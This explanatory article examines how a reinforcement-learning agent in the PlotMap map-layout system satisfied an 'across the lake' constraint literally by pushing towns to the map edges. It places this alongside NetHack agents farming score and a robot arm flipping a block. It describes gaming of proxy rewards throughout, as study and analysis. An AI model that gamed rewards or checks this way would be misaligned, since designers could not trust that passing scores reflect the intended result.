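# Literal satisfaction of spatial constraints and designer intent: how reinforcement-learning agents exploit proxy rewards in map layout

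## How is a machine taught to place a story's locations on a map?

Procedural content generation is the creation of game levels, maps and other content by algorithm. One of its tasks is layout, the choice of positions for towns, castles and other places on a map. Designers often want a layout to meet spatial constraints, which are required relations between places, or between a place and a type of terrain. An example is "a lake separates the two towns". A program can look for a suitable layout on its own if it has a formula that scores each attempt. But a layout can earn a full score and still be one the designer would reject. AI researchers have met the same problem in many other settings and call it specification gaming or reward hacking.

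The central example in map layout is *PlotMap* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a system for placing a story's locations on a game map. The researchers, who work at Autodesk Research, presented a revised version, *PlotMap* (2024), at the IEEE Conference on Games. One of their two methods trains a program by reward, and the trained program tended to move locations to the edge of the map.

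### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. In the introductory chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it as learning which action to take in each situation to maximise a numerical reward. Nobody shows the program the right actions, so it tries some, receives a reward after each one, and training shifts it towards the actions that brought higher rewards.

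The agent is the program that takes actions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze, and the environment resets after each episode.

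A person has to write the reward function, the formula that produces the number. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same textbook, Sutton and Barto give typical examples. An agent escaping a maze often gets −1 for every step, which favours quick escapes. A chess agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. They warn against adding rewards for useful-looking subgoals such as taking the opponent's pieces, because the agent might then learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. They advise rewarding what one wants achieved and leaving the agent to find out how.

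### Proxy rewards and designer intent

For many goals this advice is hard to follow. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, gives the example of the dungeon game NetHack. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would have almost nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train NetHack agents on the game's running score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and kept killing monsters, making little progress towards the amulet.

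The running score in this example is a proxy reward, a computable reward that stands in for what the designer wants. A proxy is useful when success is rare or when the goal is hard to define exactly. Dharna and colleagues give a suitably polite tone of conversation as an example of a goal that is hard to define. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that a game designer may want a "balanced" map, a preference that is hard to write as an arithmetic expression.

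The designer's intent is what the person who stated a goal would accept as meeting it. Specification gaming occurs when a system meets the stated goal to the letter but misses that intent. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. Stacking would have raised that face, but turning the red block upside down also raised it and was easier, so the agent learned to do that. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the task description, since the learning algorithm did its job of finding a way to a high reward.

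Krakovna and colleagues also give a human example of specification gaming, a student who copies another student's homework to get the right answers. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system trained on reward, where the agent gains reward through a flaw in the reward function. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly without being the intended behaviour. Dharna and colleagues use the two terms as synonyms and also count cases in which the reward is reasonable but the environment has a bug or a missing rule that lets the agent bypass the challenge. They admit that the boundary between flawed rewards and flawed environments is fuzzy, but the distinction matters for deciding whether to change the reward formula or fix the simulator.

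None of this requires an intention to cheat. Training raised the NetHack agents' score without giving them any information that camping in the early levels was unwelcome.

### What PlotMap has to solve

A story usually mentions places without fixing where they are. If a hero finds an injured dwarf in a forest, any spot in any forest on the map will do, as long as it fits the rest of the story. Wang and colleagues use the term "plot facility" for any place, such as a town, swamp or fortress, that the story mentions and that still needs coordinates.

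They define a layout task as a set of three things:

- **F**, the plot facilities, each with an identifier;
- **T**, a terrain map, divided into regions that each have a biome, meaning a terrain type such as ocean, lake or forest;
- **C**, the spatial constraints on the facilities and biomes.

An optimal solution gives coordinates to every facility in F so that the layout satisfies as many of the constraints in C as possible. Only the facilities move, and the terrain stays fixed. Wang and colleagues chose this separation because some earlier systems built the map around the plot, and in their view such maps can look contrived and are hard to combine with other demands on a game world, such as realistic geography. Because PlotMap doesn't change the terrain, the map can come from any source, such as a designer's drawing, an algorithm, or a service like Google Maps.

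The running example is a short fantasy story. The heroes meet in Marketown, north of Aquafrost Garrison, and cross the great lake that separates Hearthfire Hold from Veilstead Kingdom. They later reach Mirestep Swamp, south of Forgewind Citadel. A large language model reads the story and extracts 8 plot facilities and 6 constraints. The layout program then has to place the facilities on whatever map the designer picked.

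### How the training tasks are made

An agent needs many practice tasks to handle new stories and new maps. Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 tasks from 100 artificial maps. Each map starts as 1,000 polygons. A flooding simulation determines which polygons are ocean, coast, lake or land, and elevation is calculated from distance to the coast. Rivers run from the mountains to the nearest water, and land near fresh water is moister. Moisture and elevation determine which of nine biomes each polygon belongs to.

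The constraints come in 12 types, counting the four compass directions of each relation as one type. Six types relate facilities to a biome. A facility can be inside the biome, outside it, close to it, away from it or in some compass direction from it, and two facilities can be on opposite sides of it. Five types relate facilities to one another, by closeness, distance, compass direction, visibility, or a position between two others. The last type puts a facility in the north, south, east or west of the map.

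Wang and colleagues wrote a heuristic function for each type of constraint. The function scores how well a layout meets a given constraint, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). For example, the score for "A is close to B" rises as the distance between them shrinks and reaches 1 once the distance falls below a set threshold, after which moving A even closer doesn't change the score.

To make a task, the generating program picks one of the maps and scatters facilities over it, both at random. It then lists every possible constraint on those facilities and biomes, uses the heuristic functions to check which are true of the scattered layout, and draws a random sample of the true ones. A language model rephrases each sampled constraint as an English sentence, so that `AcrossBiomeFrom(OCEAN, fordlen_bay, snapfoot_forest)` becomes a statement that the ocean separates Fordlen Bay and Snapfoot Forest.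 The finished task contains the map, the facilities and the constraints, but not the scattered positions.

This procedure guarantees that every task has a solution, because the constraints are taken from a scattered layout that already satisfies them. But this means only that at least one layout passes the heuristic functions. No person checked whether the ocean in the scattered layout separated the bay from the forest in the sense a storyteller would mean, and the same functions that labelled the constraint as true later compute the agent's reward.

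### What the agent receives and does

The tasks in the full dataset have between 10 and 60 facilities and up to 90 constraints. For the reinforcement-learning experiments Wang and colleagues stayed at the small end, with at most 10 facilities and 10 constraints. At each step the agent receives a state with three parts:

- the map, as a colour image of 42 by 42 pixels;
- the constraints, either as English sentences or in a coded form that gives the constraint type and the facilities involved;
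- for every facility, its two coordinates, a marker that shows whether it is that facility's turn to move, and its identifier.

Existing neural networks first convert the map image and the sentences into lists of numbers. The map becomes 512 numbers and each sentence becomes 384. With four more numbers for each facility, the whole state comes to 4,392 numbers. Using the coded form of the constraints instead of sentences reduces the total to 1,782.

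Each action shifts one facility slightly left or right and up or down. The facilities take turns in a fixed order, and the program recalculates the state and the reward after every shift. Because the shifts are small, the facilities seem to drift across the map together. Wang and colleagues compared this arrangement with the more obvious one of moving all the facilities at once, using a toy problem in which two facilities both had to end up inside a lake. Random movement solved the problem in about 7% of attempts. An agent trained to move both facilities at once solved it in 0.14%, and an agent trained to move them in turn solved it in 93%. The researchers suggest this is probably because the agent cannot tell, after a joint move, which facility's shift changed the reward.

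An episode ends when the layout satisfies all the constraints or after 200 steps. With ten facilities on the map, that allows about twenty shifts each. The training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization, a common method that improves the policy through many limited adjustments.

The other method in PlotMap, an evolutionary search called CMA-ES, needs no training, but it has to recompute the satisfaction scores for every layout it tries, so it depends on a map with exact polygons. A trained agent can work from a picture, including a hand-drawn one, and needs no scores once training is over. It can also respond to changes. When Wang and colleagues dragged Marketown to another corner of a finished map, the agent moved two of the other places until they were across the lake from Marketown again, and it left Aquafrost Garrison, whose constraints still held, where it was.

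### The reward formula

During training the agent gets a reward after every step. With *n* constraints and satisfaction scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the reward *r* is:

- *r* = 1, if the layout satisfies all the constraints;
- *r* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)/*n* − 1, otherwise.

Suppose a layout fully satisfies nine of a task's ten constraints, scoring 1 on each, and half satisfies the tenth, scoring 0.5. The mean is 0.95 and the reward is −0.05. If the next shift raises the tenth score to 1, the reward rises to +1 and the episode ends. Without the special rule for complete success, the reward would have risen only to 0, so most of the gain comes from satisfying every constraint.

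Training also favours policies that satisfy every constraint quickly. Each step that leaves a constraint unmet brings a reward of zero or less, much like the −1 per step in the maze, and training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. An agent that received −0.05 on all 200 steps would collect a discounted total of about −4.3. If it received −0.05 for 49 steps and met the last constraint on the fiftieth, the total would be about −1.3.

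The formula can also give very different layouts the same reward. Ten constraints at 0.95 each give −0.05, as do nine at 1 and one at 0.5, although a designer might find the first layout nearly finished and the second plainly wrong. Every layout that brings all the scores to 1 earns the same +1. The reward depends only on the satisfaction scores, so it does not reflect how natural the arrangement looks or how far a player would have to walk between two towns, unless one of the constraints happens to measure it. The English sentences affect the reward only indirectly. The agent receives "separated by the ocean" as part of its input, but its reward comes from the heuristic function for that constraint type, and anything else a reader would take the sentence to imply has no effect on training.

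## What did the agent do when two places had to be across a lake from each other?

The agent moved the two places away from each other, towards the edges of the map. Such a layout can pass because Wang and colleagues' heuristic function counts the constraint as met "as long as there is a biome between two plot facilities". They note that designers who say two towns are across a lake from each other usually also mean that both are on the shore. The first version of *PlotMap*, from 2023, describes this behaviour more fully than the 2024 version and includes pictures that the later version omits.

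### What the motion trails show

The evidence is motion trails, lines on the map that trace each facility's path from its starting position. Wang and colleagues use one pair of pictures to compare the trained agent with random movement, with the same map and starting positions. The trained agent had no constraints to satisfy in this test, but its trails still run towards the edge of the map, which the researchers describe as a strong preference.

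The agent might have learned to move places outward only when a constraint required some separation between them, or it might have learned to do so by default. The trails without constraints suggest a default, but they are weak evidence on their own because they come from a single map and the agent had never trained on a task without constraints.

Another set of pictures shows random movement first, and then the agent's movement after 30, 90 and 133 rounds of training. The early trails often circle back and forth, and the later ones head more clearly in one direction. The tendency towards the edge appeared early. Each round used 2,000 steps and an episode had at most 200, so the agent had taken 60,000 steps over at least 300 episodes after 30 rounds, and 266,000 steps over at least 1,330 episodes after 133.

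Moving facilities outward is probably one of the easier behaviours for this agent to learn, because a policy needs little more than their coordinates to push each one towards the nearest edge. To put two towns on the shore of a lake, the policy also has to locate the lake in the map image. The image's resolution is so low that each polygon covers fewer than two pixels, and a small lake may consist of only a few polygons.

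Wang and colleagues also observed that the agent often kept moving facilities after the layout had met all the constraints. The training procedure could explain this. Episodes ended at the first complete success, so the agent never had to act on a finished layout and never received a lower reward for spoiling one. It also had no separate action for stopping, and could leave a facility in place only by choosing a shift of zero in both directions.

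The continued movement could matter when someone uses the trained agent without satisfaction scores, as they can on a hand-drawn map, because nothing in the program then detects that the layout is finished. Two towns might pass through a good position near the lake and keep moving towards the edge of the map until somebody stops them.

The trails don't show how common this was. Wang and colleagues did not count the layouts that ended with places at the edge or measure the places' average distance from the border. The 2024 version reports "a strong tendency", also without a figure. The pictures and the researchers' description show the same direction of movement, but its size is unknown.

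### Why the edge scores as well as the shore

Wang and colleagues describe the "across" constraint in words rather than as a formula, which leaves some details open, such as the partial score for a layout that narrowly misses. The obvious check is to draw a straight line between the two places and see whether it passes through the named biome, and the examples below assume something like it.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a map is 10 units wide and 10 units high, with a round lake of radius 2 at its centre. Along the horizontal line through the middle of the map, the lake begins at 3 and ends at 7. Consider two layouts for a pair of towns:

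- In the first, the towns are at (2.5, 5) and (7.5, 5). Each is half a unit from the water, and a storyteller would have no trouble calling them towns on opposite shores.
- In the second, the towns are at (0, 5) and (10, 5), on opposite edges of the map. Each is 3 units from the water, a distance greater than the radius of the lake.

The line between the towns crosses the full width of the lake in both layouts, so both get a satisfaction score of 1. If this is the only constraint, both also earn the full reward of +1. The score doesn't depend on the distance from a town to the shore, so training on this constraint doesn't favor the first layout.

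It gives the agent no reason to prefer the second one either. In fact, an agent that could reliably locate the lake would have more room for the second town if it kept the first one near the shore. If the first town is at (2.5, 5), the second can go anywhere behind the lake, which covers about 43% of the map. If the first town is at (0, 5), the lake blocks a narrower angle, so the second can go in only about 27% of the map.

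An edge layout can satisfy the literal rule. The agent may have gone to the edge so readily because, as Wang and colleagues point out, two places on different edges are likely to have several biomes between them. That helps most when the agent is poor at finding the particular biome it needs, and the test results suggest that it was.

### How often the agent met the constraints

Wang and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the layout satisfied every constraint before the episode ended. They measured each success rate over 1,000 attempts and compared the trained agents with an agent that moved the facilities at random. The table gives the results from the first version of the paper for two kinds of agent, one that received the constraints in coded form and one that received them as English sentences.

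| Test | Random movement | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| One task, from new starting positions | 23.9% | 100% (coded), 84.1% (sentences) |
| The set of 10,000 tasks | 38.7% | 44.8% and 46.1% |
| Unseen tasks | 32.2% | 36.8% and 42.4% |

Training on a single task made a very large difference. A third kind of agent, which used the CLIP model to encode the constraints, succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on the same task. But an agent that practises only one task always gets the same map and constraints, so it can learn where these particular places need to go without learning to interpret maps or constraints in general.

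The trained agents' advantage over random movement is much smaller on the 10,000 tasks, at 6.1 and 7.4 percentage points. On unseen tasks it is 4.6 and 10.2 points. With 1,000 attempts, chance typically shifts each rate by about 1.5 points, so the trained agents were probably better than random movement, though not by much.

Random movement does surprisingly well in all three tests, partly because an attempt ends at the first layout that satisfies every constraint. The facilities only have to reach such a layout once in 200 steps, and they don't have to stay there.

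In the 2024 version of the paper, performance fell quickly as the tasks became more varied. The success rate of the agent given coded constraints fell from 100% on one task to 55.1% on five and 46.1% on fifty. The agent given sentences instead fell from 84.1% to 48.2% and then to 38.5%. Random movement succeeded in about 30% of attempts on both of the larger sets.

To find out what caused the difficulty, Wang and colleagues trained agents on different sets of 100 tasks. When the tasks had the same constraints but different maps, the agents succeeded in 77.5% of attempts with coded constraints and 79.2% with constraints written as sentences, against 38.0% for random movement. When the tasks had the same map but different constraints, the rates were only 48.1% and 42.8%, against 34.5% for random movement. The researchers conclude that new constraints are harder for the agent than new maps.

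A high rate across many maps doesn't necessarily mean that the agent used the map image well. If the same two towns must always be on opposite sides of the same biome, always moving one town west and the other east might work on many maps. No experiment in the paper tests this, for instance by giving the agent a blank or incorrect image.

The agent with coded constraints almost certainly received enough information to distinguish "across the lake" from "across the ocean", but it had trouble turning that distinction into suitable movements when the constraints varied from task to task. Each constraint was coded as 123 numbers. Thirty of them are enough to identify up to three places out of ten, which leaves 93 for the type of constraint. The dataset has nine relations between places and biomes, if each compass direction counts separately, and nine biomes, which makes 81 combinations. Adding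 the 12 relations that involve no biome gives exactly 93.

All these success rates measure whether layouts met the literal constraints, as judged by the same heuristic functions that supplied the reward during training. For the lake constraint, a layout would count as a success whether both towns were on the shore or at the edge of the map. No designer rated the layouts, so even with 100% success on a single task, a designer might accept all of them or hardly any.

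The agent also failed the lake constraint outright on one of the four maps that Wang and colleagues show for their running example, the story of Marketown and its neighbours. It did not place Hearthfire Hold and Veilstead Kingdom on opposite sides of a lake. The researchers call this a typical failure, in which the agent satisfies only some of the constraints. So the agent had learned a tendency that often helped it pass the check but fell far short of guaranteeing a pass.

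### Why long distances pay

An agent that can't tell where the lake is can still improve its chances by moving the two places far apart, because the line between them then passes through more regions of the map. Suppose each region on the line independently has a probability of 0.1 of being the named biome, which is close to an equal share for each of PlotMap's nine biomes. The probability that a line through *k* regions meets the biome at least once is then 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 27% for 3 regions and 88% for 20.

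A line through 20 regions is not unusual on a PlotMap map. The polygons on these maps are Voronoi cells, so each one contains all the points closer to its own centre than to any other. Mobile phone networks divide up the landscape in a similar way if every phone connects to the nearest station. Baccelli and Jhawar (2025), in *On a Class of Dynamical Poisson-Voronoi Tessellations*, cite a known formula for how often a user travelling in a straight line switches stations. If the stations are scattered at random with density λ, the user crosses 4√λ/π cell borders per unit of distance.

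For 1,000 cells on a map one unit wide, the formula gives about 40 borders from one side to the other. PlotMap's generator spaces its polygons more evenly than chance would, which lowers the number slightly, though even a perfect honeycomb would have about 37. At 40 borders, a line through 3 regions covers about a twentieth of the map's width, and a line through 20 regions covers nearly half.

Places on different edges of a square map are farther apart on average than places scattered at random. MathWorks' *How Far Apart Are Two Random Points in a Square?* (2017) reports a simulation of a million random pairs, in which the average distance was 0.5214 times the side of the square. MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, gives an average of about 0.869 for two points on different sides. On a PlotMap map, these averages are about 21 borders for a random pair and 35 for a pair on different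 edges.

If every region were independent, a line of average length between two random places would have a 90% chance of crossing the named biome. A line of average length between places on different edges of the map would have a 98% chance, so putting the places on different edges would help only a little.

A polygon's biome is not independent of its neighbours', though. PlotMap adapted its maps from a method that the game developer Amit Patel described in a series of blog posts, including *polygon map generation part 2* (2010). Neighbouring polygons have similar elevation and moisture, so they often share a biome, and a forest or desert usually covers several polygons.

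This clustering lowers both probabilities but increases the gain from moving to the edge. Suppose biomes come in patches and a line passes through four regions, on average, before it reaches a new patch. The random pair then has about 5.5 patches between its two places, and the pair on different edges has 9. At 0.1 per patch, the probabilities are 44% and 61%, so moving to the edge adds 17 percentage points instead of 8. The patch size is a guess, so these figures show only that clustering doesn't remove the advantage of a long line.

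The choice of edges also matters. On the invented map with the round lake, two places at random positions on dry land have the lake between them in a little over a third of cases. This rises to about two thirds if they are at random points on opposite edges, but falls to about 14% if they are on neighbouring edges, such as the left and the bottom, because most lines between them only cut off a corner of the map. Moving to the edge therefore helps with a single central lake only if the places end up on opposite edges. It helps more generally with a biome that has many patches spread over the map.

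The rule for ending an episode may have made the outward drift even more useful. As two places move apart, the line between them gets longer and sweeps over new regions. An agent that drifts outward produces a series of longer and longer lines, and only one of the resulting layouts has to pass. This would also explain how a policy with little ability to find the lake could still do somewhat better than random movement. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. One test would be to train a second agent that cannot enter the outer part of the map and compare the success rates.

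### Water around the edge

The argument about long lines does not account for the map's border, where PlotMap's adapted generator begins with water. The program in Patel's *polygon map generation part 1* (2010) likewise forces the outermost polygons to be ocean, so that every map shows an island or a continent surrounded by sea.

This makes the edge an especially safe choice for constraints that involve the ocean or the coast. Land in the middle of the map has a strip of coast all the way around it, so a line from a place at sea to a place inland has to cross the coast. A line between places on opposite edges crosses it twice if it passes over the land. The story of Marketown requires the Fountain of Solace and Forgewind Citadel to be across the coast from each other, and also Hearthfire Hold and Aquafrost Garrison. An agent could often satisfy both requirements by moving places outward,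 with hardly any information about the shape of the land.

The generator defines a lake as water with no connection to the map's border, so moving two places outward doesn't guarantee that a lake will lie between them, as the failed layout for Hearthfire Hold and Veilstead Kingdom shows. But moving outward often works for the coast and the ocean, and an agent that has difficulty telling constraints apart could do the same for lakes. "Across" was also by far the most common relation in the training data, and the 2024 version of *PlotMap* attributes the movement towards the edge to that imbalance.

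Because ocean surrounds the land, a town that the agent pushes all the way to the border probably ends up in the sea, unless another constraint keeps it on land. Patel added the ocean to avoid dealing with players who walk to the edge of the map.

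## What do people mean when they say a lake separates two places?

In PlotMap's running example, six of the nine requirements put water or a coast between two places, each in different words. Hearthfire Hold and Veilstead Kingdom "are separated by a lake", Veilstead Kingdom is "across the lake from" Marketown, and another pair are "on opposing shores" of an unspecified body of water. Wang and colleagues list only one constraint type that could express any of these, `AcrossBiomeFrom`, so the same check presumably scores all six.

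Rewording the story as a list of requirements can change its meaning. The story puts Hearthfire Hold and Aquafrost Garrison on opposite sides of the coast, which suggests that one is inland and the other out at sea, perhaps on an island. The requirements put them "on opposite coasts", which ordinarily means that both are by the sea with land between them. In the story, the heroes also cross the lake that separates Hearthfire Hold and Veilstead Kingdom, so the lake is part of their route as well as a feature of the map.

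### Line, shore and travel

A sentence like "a lake separates the two towns" has at least three readings. In the tests below, A and B are the towns and L is the lake.

- Line reading: the straight line from A to B crosses L.
- Shore reading: A and B are near the water, on opposite shores. As a test, d(A, L) ≤ ε, d(B, L) ≤ ε and s(A, B) ≥ P/3. Here d is the distance to the water, ε is the largest distance that counts as near, P is the length of the whole shoreline, and s is the shorter way round the shore between the points nearest the two towns.
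- Travel reading: the lake blocks the way from A to B or makes it much longer. As a test, w(A, B) ≥ 2 × w₀(A, B), where w is the shortest walk and w₀ is what the shortest walk would be if the lake were dry land.

The thresholds of a third and two are arbitrary. Many layouts satisfy more than one reading, but a layout can also satisfy any one of them alone.

The edge layout from the invented map with the round lake satisfies only the line reading. Neither town is near the water, and the walk around the lake is about 10.8 units long instead of 10.

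A thin, horseshoe-shaped lake with a town at each tip separates the towns only on the shore reading. Both towns are at the water's edge, and anyone who follows the shore from one to the other has to go nearly halfway round the lake. But the straight line and the road between them both cross the dry gap between the tips.

The travel reading can hold alone only if there is a second obstacle, because if the straight line between two places misses the lake and nothing else is in the way, people can walk along it. Suppose an impassable mountain range runs north to south, with two towns directly opposite each other, each 3 units from the range. One pass crosses the range 4 units north of the line between the towns, and another crosses it 12 units south. The walk through the northern pass is 10 units long. If a small lake fills that pass, travellers have to use the southern one, and the walk grows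 to nearly 25 units. The lake more than doubles the journey, although neither town is near it and the line between them crosses only mountains.

The factor of two is very strict. A round lake causes the longest detour between two towns directly opposite each other on its shore, and even then the walk is only 57% longer than the direct line. Those towns fail the travel test, but few people would deny that the lake separates them.

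### What the word "across" requires

In *How Language Structures Space*, the linguist Leonard Talmy (2000) explains what a listener learns from the sentence "The plow is across the field." The field has two roughly parallel borders, the speaker is at a point on one of them, and the plow is at the facing point on the other. On this account, being at the border is part of what "across" means, which supports the shore reading and agrees with Wang and colleagues' remark about human designers.

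Talmy finds the conditions for using a word by changing one factor in a scene at a time until the word no longer fits. He finds nine conditions for saying that a board lies "across" a railway bed. For example, the board has to be roughly perpendicular to the bed, touch both edges, and not stick out by far more than the bed's width. A 50-foot board lies "over" the bed instead.

The limit on overshoot applies to boards, not pairs of towns, but a similar limit would explain why two distant cities with a pond halfway between them aren't across the pond from each other. It wouldn't settle every case, such as the invented map, where the lake is 4 units wide and the line between the edge towns extends 3 units beyond it at each end. That overshoot is not enormous.

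Whether "across" applies also depends on proportions. Talmy doubts that someone who swims the length of an oblong pool has swum "across" it, and people don't say they walked "across" a pier when they walked from one end to the other. By the same reasoning, two towns at opposite ends of a long, narrow lake are not across it from each other.

Absolute size, however, makes little difference to which preposition people choose. They say "across" both for an ant crawling over a palm and for a bus driving from one side of a country to the other. The distance ε in the shore test therefore has to grow with the size of the lake, and perhaps of the towns, rather than stay at a fixed number of kilometres.

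The word "across" doesn't indicate whether the thing in the middle is hard to pass. People use it for both rivers and playing fields. A listener who expects the lake to be an obstacle must be relying on something else, such as the verb "separates" or general knowledge about lakes.

### Function as well as geometry

General knowledge of this kind affects how people use even simple prepositions. If someone says a man is at the piano, listeners usually assume he is playing it and not just standing nearby. Coventry, Prat-Sala and Richards (2001) use this example in *The Interplay between Geometry and Function in the Comprehension of Over, Under* to introduce three experiments on what objects do as well as where they are.

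In the first experiment, 38 students at the University of Plymouth looked at drawings, such as one of a man holding an umbrella. The umbrella was upright or tilted by 45° or 90°. In some drawings it kept the rain off the man, in some the rain fell on him, and in others there was no rain. The students rated sentences such as "The umbrella is over the man" on a scale from 1 (totally inappropriate) to 7 (totally appropriate).

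The average rating was 3.81 when the umbrella kept the rain off, 3.53 when there was no rain and 2.87 when the man got wet. The umbrella's angle had a larger effect overall, with average ratings of 4.16 when it was upright, 3.77 when it was partly tilted and 2.27 when it was fully tilted. Ratings for "over" and "under" depended more on whether the umbrella worked, while ratings for "above" and "below" depended more on its angle. A second experiment replaced the umbrella and similar objects with objects such as a suitcase, and the ratings again depended on whether the object gave shelter.

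The students gave lower ratings to an umbrella that failed to keep the rain off, even when it was upright and directly above the man. The linguist Annette Herskovits, whose work Coventry and colleagues summarise, treats geometry as the core of a preposition's meaning and adds practical principles that stretch it. On her account, a pear on top of a heap of fruit can be "in" the bowl even if it sits above the rim. If function only stretched the geometry in doubtful cases like this, it shouldn't have affected the ratings when the umbrella was perfectly placed.

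People may also accept a preposition that fits the geometry poorly if the objects are functionally related. In *Function, geometry and spatial prepositions*, Coventry (1999) tested scenes in which one object did not contain the other. People accepted "in" more readily when the context gave the objects a functional relation.

People also seem to consider what will happen next. In *Spatial Prepositions and Vague Quantifiers*, Coventry, Cangelosi and colleagues showed participants pictures of a container pouring liquid towards a plate, dish or bowl. Even when the picture showed only the start of the pouring, the ratings for "over" and the other three prepositions depended on where the liquid would land. The researchers explain such findings with Coventry and Garrod's functional geometric framework, which combines the positions of objects with knowledge of how they interact, using weights that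 vary by preposition.

None of these experiments tested "across" or "separated by", so they don't establish that people use the travel reading. However, Coventry and colleagues cite similar effects for "between" and "near", which are closer to the lake case. A reader who knows that the heroes have to reach Veilstead Kingdom would probably consider the journey as well as the geometry.

### What the choice of words implies

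A straight line from Seattle to Boston passes over the Great Lakes, but hardly anyone would say that Boston is across the lake from Seattle. The sentence is true if "across the lake" only means that a straight line between the two places crosses a lake, though it is an odd way to locate two cities at opposite ends of a continent.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how a remark can convey more than it states. Listeners assume that a speaker is being cooperative, which includes being relevant and as informative as the purpose requires. They infer whatever would make the remark sensible, and Grice called this kind of inference an implicature. A speaker who meant only that two towns are far apart could have said so. If the speaker instead says that a lake separates them, listeners infer that the lake helps to find one town from the other, which it can do only if both towns are fairly near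 it.

In a related example from Talmy, "the bike is near the house" sounds normal but "the house is near the bike" sounds odd, even though the distance is the same. A speaker uses one object as a landmark for the other, and people expect landmarks to be large, permanent and already known. A lake is a good landmark for two towns on its shore but a poor one for two towns a thousand kilometres away.

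It is unclear how much of this is implicature and how much is part of the meaning of "across". Speakers can usually cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. "The towns are across the lake from each other, though both are a day's ride from the water" sounds strange but not contradictory. "The plow is across the field, but nowhere near the field" sounds much worse. Nearness may therefore be required for some uses of "across" and only expected for others. A designer who expects towns on the shore will be unhappy with the edge layout in either case.

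The difference matters more for a program, because an implicature depends on what else the speaker could have said. If a famous mountain range also lies between the two towns, a speaker who mentions the lake probably has a reason for choosing it. A program could not discover that reason by measuring the distances between the towns and the lake.

The program that generates PlotMap's training sentences samples them at random from the constraints that a scattered layout happens to meet, so nobody chose a landmark such as the ocean because it was helpful. Many of the sentences are therefore probably like the one about Seattle and Boston, true of the layout but not what a person looking at it would have said.

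### Exact definitions of spatial relations

Researchers who work on maps and databases have tried to define spatial relations precisely enough for a computer to use. One of the best-known systems, the region connection calculus, starts with a single relation, C(x, y), which means that region x connects with region y. It uses C to define other relations, such as two regions overlapping or one lying inside the other.

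Some evidence suggests that people think in similar categories. When Knauff, Rauh and Renz asked people to group drawings of two circles by similarity, the results agreed with the region connection calculus in several important respects. *The Egenhofer–Cohn Hypothesis or Topological Relativity* reviews a series of experiments on how people understand geographic events and reports that not all the results support the strong version of this idea.

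A relation between two regions is not enough to express that a lake separates two towns. If the lake and the towns don't touch one another, each pair is disconnected, whether the lake lies between the towns or far to the north of both. Majic, Naghizade and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *RIM* about any three separate objects, and describe earlier attempts to define "between" as a relation among three things.

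In one of those attempts, Clementini and Billen divide the plane into five zones by drawing the tangents that the two outer objects share. The middle zone is the convex hull of the two objects (the smallest shape without dents that contains both), minus the objects themselves. A third object is between the other two if part of its interior lies in that zone. When the outer objects are points, as PlotMap's facilities are, the convex hull is the straight line that joins them, so the definition is the same as the line reading.

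Majic and colleagues decide whether an object is between two others by using rays, which are straight lines with one end touching each of the two outer objects. The object is between them if it is completely inside the area the rays cover, and not between them if it is completely outside. Any other case is debatable. Among 337 groups of three buildings at the University of Melbourne, they found 13 clear cases of "between", 97 clear cases of "not between" and 227 debatable ones.

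By this standard, a lake could never be clearly between two point-like towns, because only one ray runs from one point to the other and a lake can't fit inside a line. Even if the towns had some area, a lake wider than both would extend beyond the space between them and count as debatable.

Bloch, Colliot and Cesar (2006), in *On the ternary spatial relation "Between"*, argue that the relation is vague by nature and depends on context, so their definitions allow for degrees. Most definitions wrongly count an object as between two others when it is hidden in a hollow of one and out of sight of the other. They use visibility to deal with this case. Degrees would suit a satisfaction score that runs from 0 to 1, but someone still has to decide what the degrees should measure.

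Using a straight line to define "between" is also a choice. Gärdenfors (2024), in *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, describes a version of "between" that uses distance and angle from a central point. If that point is the centre of a round lake, a village on the shore can be between two others because people pass it on the way round, even though it is far from the straight line joining them.

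### Loopholes in stricter checks

The most obvious fix to the line check is to also require both towns to be within ε of the water. This rules out the edge layout, but a town in the middle of the lake still passes because its distance from the water is zero. PlotMap's general rules don't keep facilities out of lakes, and Wang and colleagues' toy problem required two facilities to be in a lake. So the check must also require both towns to be on dry land.

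Two villages can then satisfy the constraint by facing each other across a narrow inlet. Suppose the round lake of radius 2 has an inlet 0.1 units wide and 1 unit long, with a village on either side of its mouth. Both villages are on dry land at the water's edge, and the line between them crosses water that belongs to the lake. A storyteller who wanted a great lake between two kingdoms would not accept this layout, because only 0.1 units of water separate the villages.

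The shoreline condition in the shore test, s(A, B) ≥ P/3, excludes these villages because the way round the inlet is only about 14% of the shoreline. But if the inlet is longer than about 3.1 units, the villages at its mouth pass again.

The same condition can reject good layouts. Loch Ness in Scotland is about 37 kilometres long and very narrow. If it were a rectangle 1.5 kilometres wide, its shoreline would be 77 kilometres long, and two villages facing each other over the water would meet the condition only along the middle 13 kilometres, because the way round would be too short nearer either end. Two towns at the far ends of the loch would easily meet it, although Talmy's swimming pool example suggests that people wouldn't call them "across" the loch from each other.

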